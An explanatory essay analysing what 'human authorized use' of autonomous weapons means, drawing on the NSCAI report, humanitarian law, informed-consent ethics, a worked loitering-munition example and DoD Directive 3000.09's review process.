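# What "human authorized use" of autonomous weapons means, and how ethics can make it operational

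## The phrase and the weapons it applies to

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Such weapons are older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. Warships have long carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can fire on incoming missiles by itself. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts it among the systems with autonomous functions that the United States has fielded for decades. Some newer weapons search over land for minutes or hours and use AI to recognize their targets. Governments, lawyers and soldiers disagree about what part people must keep in such attacks.

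The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise it and the president. The commission's final report, published in March 2021, covers weapons in the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. There the commission first judged that armed forces have used AI-enabled and autonomous weapons in keeping with humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, and can continue to do so, "provided their use is authorized by a human commander or operator" and the weapons are "properly designed and tested". It also judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures were good enough to ensure this, that there was little evidence of equally rigorous procedures among US competitors, and that the United States should not support a global ban.

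### The commission's reasons

The commission based its judgment partly on accuracy, arguing that better target recognition could reduce misidentification, which it called the leading cause of inadvertent engagements in combat. In an endnote, it cites a study of the war in Afghanistan, where misidentification accounted for about half of the incidents in which US forces caused civilian casualties. Because that figure reflects human errors, it doesn't show how often a machine would have misidentified the same people. The commission claimed only a potential for improvement.

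The commission also argued that designers can and should build weapons that follow human directions on how much civilian harm an attack may risk. In its view, a human commander still does the moral weighing.

The argument about accountability matters most for the meaning of the phrase. NSCAI held that a person should answer for the development, testing, use and behavior of any autonomous weapon, but that this does not require a person to oversee every step of an attack. Once a human has authorized an engagement against "a target or group of targets", the weapon can complete the later steps alone and the human remains accountable. How many steps it may complete alone depends on the uncertainty of its behavior, the gravity of the threat and the time available to act. A weapon that spends a long time over a city may need fresh authorization more often than an equivalent one underwater or in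 space, where conditions change less and there are fewer people. Where feasible and necessary, planners should build in points at which the weapon waits for a human to review its status and approve its next actions.

The commission rejected a rule that a human must explicitly approve each step. The commissioners thought the rule was unrealistic and feared that commanders would respond by switching to unguided weapons, which are less precise and might do more collateral damage. That prediction is plausible, but the chapter offers no evidence for it.

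An endnote adds that a commander is clearly accountable for a well-designed and well-tested weapon that correctly carries out the commander's intent. The endnote is much less definite about a weapon that works as designed but hits something the commander never intended, saying only that states should have rigorous procedures for holding individuals to account.

### Four loose terms

In *Ethics*, a paper for the US Naval War College, Coffey (2021) pointed out that the 747-page final report has comparatively little on what authorization or proper design and testing consists of, and proposed that ethics should supply that detail. The criticism is fair, and a close reading of the chapter strengthens it.

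The commission applied "authorized" to three different things. In its judgment, a human authorizes the *use* of a weapon. In its explanation, a human authorizes an *engagement* against a target or group of targets. At the built-in pauses, a human authorizes the weapon's *next actions*. A commander who approves a two-hour patrol by an armed drone has authorized its use, but perhaps not an engagement or the drone's next actions.

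"Use" is just as vague. It could mean a single strike, a launch, a patrol or a deployment lasting weeks. The longer the use, the less the authorizer can know in advance about what will happen.

"Commander or operator" lets either person satisfy the condition, though they tend to know different things. The commander knows the plan, the wider situation and the legal advice, while the operator knows what is on the screen. The commission reserved the weighing of civilian harm for the commander. An operator's approval alone would therefore satisfy the wording, but civilian harm might not be weighed unless someone higher up had already done it.

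The commission gave "properly" some content by referring readers to another chapter for its recommendations on testing. But the chapter on weapons sets no maximum error rate for a weapon and no range of conditions in which it must have been tested.

Writers differ on how "autonomous" relates to "authorized". In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets "free of direct human authorization". That definition makes a human-authorized autonomous weapon sound like a contradiction, mostly because authorization has two meanings here. Ramos is referring to approval of the particular target, while the commission's sentence requires only approval of the use.

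### Kinds of weapon, and the loop

The most widely quoted definitions come from the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon in essentially the same way as the definition given at the start. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that can attack without human input but lets a person stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may track those targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator still decides what to attack.

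Much therefore depends on what counts as a specific target group. The Department of Defense gives as examples a particular flight of enemy aircraft and a particular formation of enemy tanks. It excludes a general class of targets and a particular type of target, such as one model of tank. These definitions date from 2023 and may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive. Gallego (2026), a letter from a US senator to the secretary of defense, raises concerns about that memorandum.

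Academic writers more often refer to a loop, meaning the cycle in which a weapon finds, selects and attacks a target. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, "in the loop" roughly matches the semi-autonomous category, and "on the loop" comes closest to the operator-supervised one.

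The loop terms describe a person's position at the moment of attack, but not what that person approved or what they knew when they approved it. Justice Everywhere's *What’s the problem with killer robots?* cites the case of a Patriot missile battery that shot down a British fighter jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot was nearly autonomous but left the final launch decision to its crew, so there was a human in the loop. The crew authorized the launch without anyone meaning to authorize an attack on a British aircraft.

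The same can happen without any machine. Ramos describes a firefight in the Afghan mountains in August 2009 where radio intercepts, the platoon's snipers and its machine-gun team all placed the enemy in one location. Ramos authorized the platoon to fire, but it engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

A weapon's label can also change. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack, which puts the human in the loop. The difference lies in the operating procedure, which a commander could in principle change between missions.

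It can also be unclear how far an approval reaches. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, seen from the air twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt them one by one. An operator selected the group, so the case looked semi-autonomous at launch. Whether the approval still covers a lone tank in a wood, which may not have belonged to the formation, depends on what the order authorized, and the loop terms don't specify that.

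### The law that applies to an attack

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, sets out three rules of humanitarian law that apply to anyone who authorizes an attack. It stresses that these rules bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, since a weapon cannot comply with the law or break it.

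*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. The law also forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as attacks with a weapon that the user cannot aim at a specific military objective or whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires.

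*Proportionality* applies when the target is lawful but the attack may also harm civilians. It forbids the attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Harm and advantage have no common unit. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that comparing them calls for human judgment, and report that many experts think statistical tools can support that judgment without replacing it.

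*Precautions in attack* are duties of care. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate. The commission named distinction, proportionality and accountability in the reasons for its first judgment, but left out precautions. This omission is notable because the duty to cancel is the hardest to meet with a weapon that no one can recall.

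US forces commonly divide an attack into six steps:

1. Find a possible target.
2. Fix its position.
3. Track it.
4. Decide whether to attack it, and with what (the "target" step).
5. Engage it.
6. Assess the damage, and decide whether to strike again.

CNAS (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes an engagement as a "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain. It notes that the US military began to field munitions that complete this sequence by themselves once a human has fired them. The human decision to use such a munition comes before the first step of the sequence, rather than at the fourth step as with a rifle.

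On one view, the attack legally begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues hold that it begins at activation, because from then on the weapon directly endangers anyone and anything in its area that fits its target profile (the sensor pattern it treats as a target). If they are right, the authorizer has to apply all three rules at launch to everything the weapon might do before it stops.

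### The radar example

Suppose a commander launches twelve loitering munitions into an area of 20 by 20 kilometers for two hours. A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it. These twelve home on the signals of air-defense radars and have no radio link after launch. The area is 400 square kilometers, or about 33 per munition.

This technology already exists. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy radars since the early 1990s, and according to Just Security, it is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Coffey describes it as flying to an area and hunting there for specific targets.

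The twelve munitions are autonomous by the same definition, because "air-defense radars in this square" describes a type of target within a boundary, not a specific target group. They have no radio link, so they cannot be operator-supervised either. The same munitions could have counted as semi-autonomous if the commander had selected three radars that scouts had located, and launched the munitions so that their sensors would probably encounter only those three.

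At launch the commander knows:

- the target profile, and how the munitions performed against it in tests;
- the boundary and the time limit, and that there can be at most twelve strikes;
- what intelligence had reported, up to that moment, about enemy radars and civilians in the area;
- that nobody can call the munitions back.

The commander does not know:

- which radars the munitions will strike, or whether they will find any;
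- where in the 400 square kilometers, and when in the two hours, each strike will come;
- who will be near the radar at that moment (a mobile radar may have parked beside a clinic since the last photograph);
- whether a matching signal really comes from an air-defense radar, and not from a decoy or some civilian transmitter that resembles one;
- how much damage the strikes will do, which someone will have to establish by other means, since the munitions cannot report back.

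The software may be a very simple rule that makes the weapon dive if the signal matches. Boulanin and colleagues point out that the effects of even such rule-based weapons are hard to predict, because the same output has different consequences in different surroundings. So the commander has to judge proportionality across every place where a radar might turn up, and take any precautions before launch.

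The commission's advice is hard to apply in this case. It wanted more frequent authorization in changing and populated places, but without a radio link the commander can authorize more often only by launching for shorter periods. It is also unclear whether the commander has met the commission's condition. The commander authorized the *use* by ordering the launch. But if authorizing an engagement means approving "a target or group of targets", the answer depends on whether all the air-defense radars that happen to transmit in that square during those two hours count as a group. They do not under the Pentagon's definition of a specific target group, and the commission never specified whether it meant "group" in that sense or a looser one.

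## What it is to authorize the use of a weapon

The commission made its judgment depend on authorization without analyzing what kind of act that is. Medical ethicists have examined it more closely, because a surgeon's cut would be an assault without the patient's permission. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) defines informed consent as an authorization by a patient who substantially understands the treatment, is substantially free of other people's control, and acts intentionally. On this account, a person who authorizes something takes on responsibility for it and gives someone else the authority to carry it out, and must understand that they are doing both.

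Similarly, a commander who orders a launch uses the authority of their post to let a crew fire, and answers for the result. But patients give up their own protection, whereas commanders permit force against other people, who keep every protection humanitarian law gives them. Authorization therefore settles who permitted the attack and on what understanding, but it can't make the attack lawful.

Weapons also differ from surgeons in that they can't accept responsibility. A surgeon who accepts a patient's permission accepts responsibility for operating carefully. Faden and Beauchamp hold that the patient then either shares responsibility for the consequences or bears all of it, as long as the surgeon isn't negligent. With a weapon, the responsibility a human subordinate would have carried falls on the commander, the crew and the people who built and tested the weapon, or, as some philosophers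 argue, on nobody.

### Acts that are easy to confuse with authorizing

A person can cause a weapon to be used without authorizing its use, as when a sailor bumps a launch switch. A commander can also authorize an attack that never happens because all the munitions fail to launch.

An officer who watches a weapon's screen and can stop the weapon is *supervising* it, though someone else may have authorized the mission hours earlier. In the radar example, the commander authorizes an attack that nobody can supervise.

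*Controlling* a weapon means being able to change what it does. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update of the Pentagon's directive, defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it when necessary. By that definition, nobody can control the twelve munitions after launch. The memorandum also makes controllability a design requirement for all AI that US national security agencies adopt. If the munitions' software counts as AI (a simple signal-matching rule may not), a launch could conflict with that policy even if a commander authorized it.

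*Delegating* to a person lets that person judge what the commander would want. Under the rules of US agency law reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an agent may do what they reasonably understand the principal to want at the moment they decide how to act, and their authority can end when circumstances should lead them to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Lawyers use these rules mainly for business dealings, but armies rely on the same kind of judgment. A lieutenant with orders to destroy the radars in the square, who finds one parked beside a clinic, can work out that the commander would want to hear about it first. A munition has no understanding of the commander's wishes and dives anyway. Before launch, the commander therefore has to put into the order and the settings whatever a lieutenant would have worked out on the spot.

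*Not objecting* is the weakest of these. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who goes along with a doctor's instructions to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without having permitted it. What counts as consent is still disputed for people who lack the mental capacity to decide on their own care. In 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that such a person can validly consent to confinement by showing contentment with it. Wells (2026), in *Contentment is not consent*, calls this a category error, because consent is the communicated exercise of a power and contentment is only a state of mind. But the draft code of practice that the court accepted requires evidence of a positive attitude, so neither side treats a lack of objection as enough.

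Some weapons make it easy to confuse failing to stop a shot with authorizing it. Suppose a defense system fires unless an operator presses a veto button within ten seconds. An operator who does nothing hasn't authorized the shot, but the officer who switched the system to that mode may have.

### Five conditions

These comparisons suggest conditions that a valid authorization of a weapon's use should meet:

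1. Authority: the person holds a post that entitles them to permit this use of force.
2. Knowledge: they understand how the weapon behaves, how it fails and what it is likely to meet.
3. Specificity: they approve a description of the attack that excludes whatever they would refuse if someone asked.
4. Freedom to refuse: they could have said no.
5. An end: they can withdraw the permission, or it lapses at a limit they fixed beforehand.

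This list is an original synthesis of conditions supported by medical ethics, agency law and military policy, none of which proposes the full set. The closest equivalent for weapons is in *Meaningful Human Command*, where the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt (2023) argues that commanders are responsible for autonomous systems only if the commanders have autonomy, knowledge and capability.

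Authority runs down the chain of command, but rank alone doesn't make an authorization valid. Faden and Beauchamp describe a 19-year-old who decides, after years of thought, to give her twin sister a kidney in a state where people under 21 can't consent to surgery. She has authorized the operation in the full sense, but her consent has no legal effect. Conversely, a hospital patient's signature can satisfy the rules even if the patient understood little. Both can happen in armies. A well-informed operator may lack the authority to release weapons, and an officer with that authority may sign whatever the staff puts in front of them. The commission's wording excludes the operator only if "authorized" is read as requiring rank, and the officer only if it is read as requiring understanding, so it makes most sense to require both.

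The Department of Defense distinguishes people who authorize the use of a weapon from those who direct its use and those who operate it, and requires all of them to take appropriate care and comply with the law of war. A commander must therefore take appropriate care even when the operator does too.

An authorizer needs knowledge, but a briefing doesn't guarantee it and isn't strictly necessary for it. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a physician can give well-informed consent to a procedure without being told anything about it. Devitt adds that commanders don't decide autonomously when they receive only partial information, chosen to serve someone's agenda. In one of Devitt's examples, a sensor reports with 95% confidence that it has detected an enemy truck. The figure is trustworthy in conditions close to the training data, but an enemy might have put out cardboard wheels to fool the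 sensor. The commander needs to know when the figure can be trusted, as well as the figure itself.

Some bioethicists would require less understanding for valid consent. *Advance research directives* describes their view that consent is a declaration that changes what people may do to one another, not the solitary act of a maximally informed person. A weaker requirement may suit patients who accept a risk to themselves. But when commanders understand less, other people bear the extra risk, which is a good reason to keep the requirement strict for weapons.

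Authorization can't require the commander to foresee each strike, however, because that would rule out the radar launch by definition, along with a good deal of artillery fire. A more sensible requirement is that the commander can estimate how often the weapon goes wrong and judge whether the mission justifies that risk. Suppose 2% of the munitions' dives in tests hit something other than an air-defense radar (an invented figure). If all twelve munitions dive and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. The errors may well not be independent, since one civilian transmitter could attract several munitions. A commander who knows only that a test report says "98% accurate" therefore doesn't know enough to authorize the launch.

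Specificity matters because people consent to things under descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as one person agreeing to another's action "under a certain description". O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, calls consent referentially opaque, meaning that it doesn't carry over from one description to another, even a closely related one. The commander approved attacks on "air-defense radars in this square". One of those radars may also be "the radar beside the clinic", but the commander never approved an attack under that description.

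Using a machine adds a further gap, because the commander approves a description but the munition responds to a target profile, which decoys and civilian transmitters can also match. Better testing narrows this gap but doesn't help in the clinic case, where the munition has correctly found an air-defense radar. Only a narrower order or better information about the area would help there.

Orders don't have to be as detailed as possible. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, argue that consent can't be fully specific and that more specific consent isn't always ethically better. Faden and Beauchamp likewise allow broad authorizations, which let someone act within general guidelines, as well as narrow ones for a single procedure. An eighty-page order that no commander has time to read would fail the knowledge condition, however specific it was. This is why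 the list requires only that the description exclude what the authorizer would refuse.

Officers always work under the threat of discipline, which limits their freedom to refuse. Wells notes that English law may not recognize a parent's agreement to hand over a child's care as real consent if the parent gave it under threat of court proceedings. But authorization doesn't require everyone in the chain of command to be free to refuse. If a general orders a launch and leaves the commander no discretion, the general is the authorizer and the commander is carrying out the order, although the commander must still refuse a plainly unlawful one. The condition fails when nobody in the chain was in a position to refuse, for instance because each person took the decision as already made by someone else or by the software. Devitt counts coercion, manipulation and automation bias (the tendency to accept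 a machine's output without enough checking) as ways a commander can lose the autonomy that responsibility requires. Approvals under extreme time pressure raise the same worry.

### When nobody can recall the weapon

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a medical intervention as impermissible if the patient has expressed a change of mind, even after repeatedly consenting to it. Wells adds that surgery is an event, with one moment of agreement, while confinement is a continuing state, so consent to it has to persist and the person can withdraw it at any moment. This distinction fits weapons well, since a rifle shot is an event, while a two-hour patrol by twelve armed munitions is much more like a continuing state.

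The commander in the radar example can't withdraw anything after launch. If news of a ceasefire arrives at minute 20, the munitions will keep searching for targets for another 100 minutes. The only substitute is to set in advance when the authorization ends, which is normal in law. Williston, in *Termination Of Agent's Authority*, observes that an authority may fix its own limits or contain conditions that end it automatically. The Department of Defense also expects weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intended, and otherwise to stop or obtain further input from an operator. These munitions can only stop, because they have no radio link through which to receive that input.

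When a weapon cannot be recalled, its time limit has to take the place of withdrawing the authorization. The limit is a crude substitute, because it takes effect at the same moment whether the news is good or bad. But the commander can choose how long a mistake may last. If four half-hour launches replaced a single two-hour launch, with a new decision before each one, the news at minute 20 would leave 10 minutes of danger instead of 100. However, the crew would have to expose itself more often, and munitions that find nothing may be lost. A reasonable rule, though no source states it in this form, is that a weapon beyond recall should run no longer than the commander's information about the area stays reliable. Under that rule, two hours is too long if mobile radars and civilian traffic change the picture every half hour.

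The weapon must also be physically unable to attack beyond the limit. If the order expires at 14:00 but the warheads stay armed until the munitions run out of fuel at 14:40, the weapon remains dangerous for 40 minutes after the permission ends.

### The radar example at four levels

A human decision can enter the example at several levels. The division below is an analytical device rather than a scheme from military doctrine.

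| Level | What a human decides | What remains for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon type approved for the theater | That units in the region may use this munition against air-defense radars, and under what general rules | Nothing yet, since no one has launched anything. Without a later human decision, it would be the whole attack |
| This launch into this area | The number of munitions, the target profile, the boundary, the two hours, and how much civilian harm the mission could justify | Which matching signals to attack, where, when and in what order |
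| This known radar battery | That these particular radars are military and worth attacking despite the expected harm | Finding the radars again, recognizing their signals, and timing and steering the dives |
| This aim point now | That a munition should strike this vehicle, at this spot, at this moment | Steering in the last seconds |

The theater approval satisfies the authority condition but little else. The general who gives it can't weigh civilian harm in a place that nobody has chosen yet. The approval only permits later commanders to consider the weapon, and if their staffs treat it as more than that, nobody may ever weigh the harm to civilians.

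The launch order can be a valid authorization, provided the commander would accept a strike at every place and time it allows. In an empty desert, that might be true of the whole square. If the square contains a small town, it probably isn't, but the commander can often fix this by excluding a small part of the search area. Excluding a circle with a 2-kilometer radius around the town removes about 12.6 square kilometers, or 3% of the search area. Before signing, the commander should check that the munitions can be kept out of an excluded zone inside the search area.

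Selecting a known battery comes closest to authorizing an engagement in the commission's sense. The remaining doubt is about movement, as with the scattered tanks in the Just Security example, so an order at this level should specify whether the approval still applies if the radars move, and up to what distance.

Nobody can approve an aim point for these munitions, because they have no communications link. If they had one, approval at this level would be the most specific, though not necessarily the best informed, as the Patriot crew's mistake in 2003 showed. A late approval is a valuable check on the launch decision but a poor replacement for it, because an operator with one camera image and a few seconds may know less about the surroundings than a commander who has studied the square for a day.

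The commission's wording is loose enough that a government could point to a theater-level approval and claim to have met the commission's condition. Under the five conditions, that claim could be true only if the approval were a launch order or something narrower.

### Advance control directives

If the real decision comes before launch, it ought to be a careful one and leave a record. Devitt's proposal is the most developed version of this idea. It takes its model from advance care directives, documents in which patients lay down which treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide. An *advance control directive* would do the same for an autonomous system during a period when people can't usefully intervene. Devitt doesn't number the premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

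1. Commanders are responsible for what a system does only if they decided freely, knew the circumstances, were capable of the decision and could reasonably foresee its consequences.
2. People often can't meet those conditions in real time. Some systems act too fast to follow, some act so slowly that attention fades, and some act in numbers that no one can oversee at once.
3. People can be responsible for results that come long after their decision. Devitt's example is someone who plants a garden and feels responsible for the harvest six months later.
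4. Medicine already has an instrument through which an earlier decision governs later actions on which a life depends.
5. Such a decision carries weight if the process behind it was good, with full information, mental capacity and repeated conversations with experts. Commanders could go through an equally careful process.
6. Trust between people and AI in military operations can take the form of an explicit contract.

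Devitt concludes that a commander who prepares and signs such a directive could authorize a system's future actions and be morally and legally responsible for them. The commander would prepare it largely in simulation, with lawyers, engineers and operational experts taking part. Planners would speed up slow operations, and slow down fast ones so that the commander could work through each decision. The directive's contents would include the system's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the commander's aims and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for each function, and what records the system must keep. Devitt argues that a justified autonomous weapon should have a directive, but doesn't argue that any particular weapon is justified.

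The fast, slow and numerous systems in the second premise pose real problems, and the demand for a careful process is sensible even if one rejects the garden analogy. The analogy is weaker support because feeling responsible isn't the same as being responsible, and because a gardener can come back to weed, while someone who authorizes a weapon may not be able to intervene later.

The medical analogy also has problems. Devitt considers the objection that commanders, unlike patients, don't put themselves at risk by signing, and replies that they risk legal liability and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they think wrong. This is a fair reply about motivation, but it doesn't address the fact that patients make decisions about their own bodies, while commanders make them about other people's lives. A patient's directive also takes effect when the patient can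 no longer decide, whereas the commander in the radar example has lost only the connection, can still decide, and may have changed their mind about the attack. If anything, the medical model supports a radio link wherever one is feasible, with the directive as a fallback.

Many soldiers would object more simply that war changes faster than any directive can foresee. Devitt supplies much of the evidence for this. Medical directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but there is much evidence that they often have no effect on the outcomes that matter, because illness develops in ways nobody discussed. Devitt also recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster, though commanders there could at least depart from it.

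Devitt replies that machines, unlike people, can be limited. Planners may be able to pick out a subset of functions whose results they can accept, and the machine won't stray from what the commander authorized. As it stands, this answers only half of the complaint, because the battlefield is still unpredictable even when the machine is not. A munition that follows its directive perfectly will still attack the radar beside the clinic.

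A stronger reply combines the limits with a rule for surprises. In Devitt's scheme, the system compares what it senses with the baseline data in the directive and notes any difference. A further rule could require it to hold fire whenever the difference is large. This works for changes the sensors can detect. For example, a torpedo seeking one particular ship, a case close to one Devitt considers relatively uncontroversial, could abandon the attack if the sound it detects doesn't match. The radar munitions sense only radio signals, so they couldn't apply a clause about clinics. The directive for such weapons has to rely on the cruder limits of place and time, and with only those limits, a careful commander may be willing to authorize very few uses over inhabited land.

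### The conditions applied to older weapons

For more than a century, armed forces have used weapons that act after the last human decision. The five conditions would probably be too strict if they ruled out all of these weapons, and of little use if they allowed all of them. The verdicts here are inferences from the conditions, since none of the sources applies the conditions to these weapons.

Among older weapons, the naval mine is the hardest case for authorization. The officer who orders the minefield may have full authority, good charts and complete freedom to refuse. But a mine can stay active for months, by which time the officer's knowledge of shipping in the area is worthless, and any vessel that matches the trigger will set it off. Unless the mine disarms itself or someone can switch it off, the authorization has no end. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines prohibited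 drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of those who laid them, so a time limit took the place of withdrawing the authorization. The US Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive on autonomy, so the directive's rules on human judgment don't apply to them.

A ship's automatic defense gun, such as the Phalanx, is a good example of authorized use, even though it selects its own targets. The captain authorizes its use by switching it to automatic mode. At that moment the captain knows the ship's surroundings and has approved a narrow description of targets, namely objects approaching the ship as a missile would. The crew can switch the gun off but may not have time to stop a particular burst, so they can withdraw authorization for the mode more readily than for a single shot. The authorization becomes doubtful if friendly aircraft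 are flying nearby. The Pentagon exempts supervised weapons of this kind from its senior review when they defend crewed ships or bases against attacks by objects such as missiles.

With a homing missile fired beyond sight, a person selects a ship or aircraft and the missile's seeker finds it only after launch. The Department of Defense counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will meet only the selected targets when it switches on. This requires crews to do their best but sets no minimum probability. Still, the missile meets the conditions fairly well in open water, mainly because its flight is short. At 270 meters per second it covers 80 kilometers in about five minutes, during which a ship at 30 knots can move about 4.6 kilometers. The commander's information is therefore a little out of date when the missile arrives,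 and in a crowded strait the seeker could find a ferry instead of the selected ship.

How long a weapon stays dangerous and how fast its surroundings change in that time matter more to these results than how much the weapon does by itself. The gun selects its own targets and passes, while a mine with a very simple trigger fails. The radar munitions, which stay dangerous for two hours, fall between the missile and the mine. They are closer to the missile over a desert, and closer to the mine over a district where people live and radars move every half hour.

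## The American standard of appropriate human judgment

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 already governs the part people must play in autonomous attacks by US forces. The department first issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version, which used the same phrase, was in force when the NSCAI judged the Pentagon's procedures good enough.

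The directive is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It also covers only weapons, so a separate program that recommends targets to a commander falls outside it, even if the commander accepts every recommendation. Just Security expects this focus on the individual weapon to become harder to maintain as armed forces connect weapons, sensors and planning software into larger networks.

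### The wording

The central sentence is about design, so a weapon complies if its users *can* exercise judgment, whether or not a particular commander does. Under other passages, the armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment, and the department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, require its personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The department wrote "commanders and operators" where the commission wrote "commander or operator", so a design must let both exercise judgment.

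The word *appropriate* is deliberately flexible. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the environment where a weapon operates. A ship's crew may have hours to choose a target on shore but only seconds to respond to a missile attack. Other relevant factors include the weapon's function and the ways it might fail. These factors are sensible, but the directive sets no minimum level of judgment, so a designer can't tell from them how little is too little. The people who decide what is appropriate also work for the department seeking the weapon.

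The directive refers to "levels" of human judgment but doesn't provide a scale for them. The best clue to their meaning is in the instructions for the senior review, the extra approval that some autonomous weapons need. Officials must check for human judgment in the "planning and employment processes" that the weapon's developers envision, so judgment before launch counts. A commander who spends a day studying an area, sets the boundaries and then orders a launch may exercise a great deal of judgment, even if nobody watches the attack. Several people can also share this responsibility, though the directive doesn't specify who must consider what.

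Judgment over the use of force is different from control over a weapon, as the US government explained in a 2018 working paper for UN talks in Geneva. An operator who can direct everything a weapon does but approves each suggested strike by reflex has plenty of control and exercises hardly any judgment. A captain who fires a homing missile may have thought hard about whether to fire, even though he gives up control of its path. US officials have also argued that computers perform some functions better than people. If so, requiring manual control of every function could make attacks less accurate.

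The reflexive operator example is a good argument that control isn't sufficient, but not that it's unnecessary. Good judgment at launch doesn't help if news of a ceasefire arrives when no one can stop the weapon. Judgment is also harder to inspect than control. Engineers can measure whether a stop command works within two seconds, but not whether a commander really thought about the clinic.

In practice the Department of Defense requires more than human judgment. Weapons must operate within a time and area consistent with their users' intentions. Their controls must show the weapon's status and give operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department's ethical principles also require it to be able to disengage or deactivate deployed AI that shows unintended behavior. These requirements amount to control, so the American position differs less from the rival standard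 than its wording suggests.

### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

News reports often make the directive sound stricter than it is. Small Wars Journal (2026), for example, describes it as a policy that "requires human oversight in the use of autonomous weapons". Some people even believe that the United States bans such weapons or requires a human in the loop.

The text doesn't ban any kind of autonomous weapon or use the phrase "in the loop". Its definition of an autonomous weapon includes operator-supervised weapons but "is not limited to" them, so the department plainly had in mind weapons that nobody can override after launch. The armed forces may develop and field these weapons if they get extra approval. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, made the same point publicly at the time.

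The directive leaves the decision to authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons to three senior officials. According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the US military doesn't currently authorize the deployment of any such weapon. That may describe what the military does, but it overstates the restriction in the text.

The belief probably persists because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, which makes that route much easier. Developers therefore have a reason to keep a person selecting the targets, though no rule requires them to.

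### The senior review, step by step

The process starts with classification. Every autonomous weapon needs the review unless it falls under an exemption or an earlier approval already covers it. A weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode counts as autonomous. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise the armed services on doubtful cases. The Department of Defense exempts four groups:

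- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks, and that target objects only;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again against objects only;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

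No exemption covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets, or one that goes out to find and destroy objects, even with an operator watching.

A weapon that isn't exempt needs senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development, which for most programs begins after the preliminary design review. Before fielding, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Early research needs no senior approval, and neither do exercises or experiments with a prototype, because the department doesn't count them as fielding.

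The officials have to verify different things at the two stages:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls, the doctrine and the training allow it |
| Time and place | The weapon will keep to limits its users intend, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate item |
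| Risk to anything that isn't a target | The target-selection logic and the planned way of using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | There are plans for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
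| Users | No separate item | Operators and commanders have adequate training, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| AI | There are plans to follow the department's ethical principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
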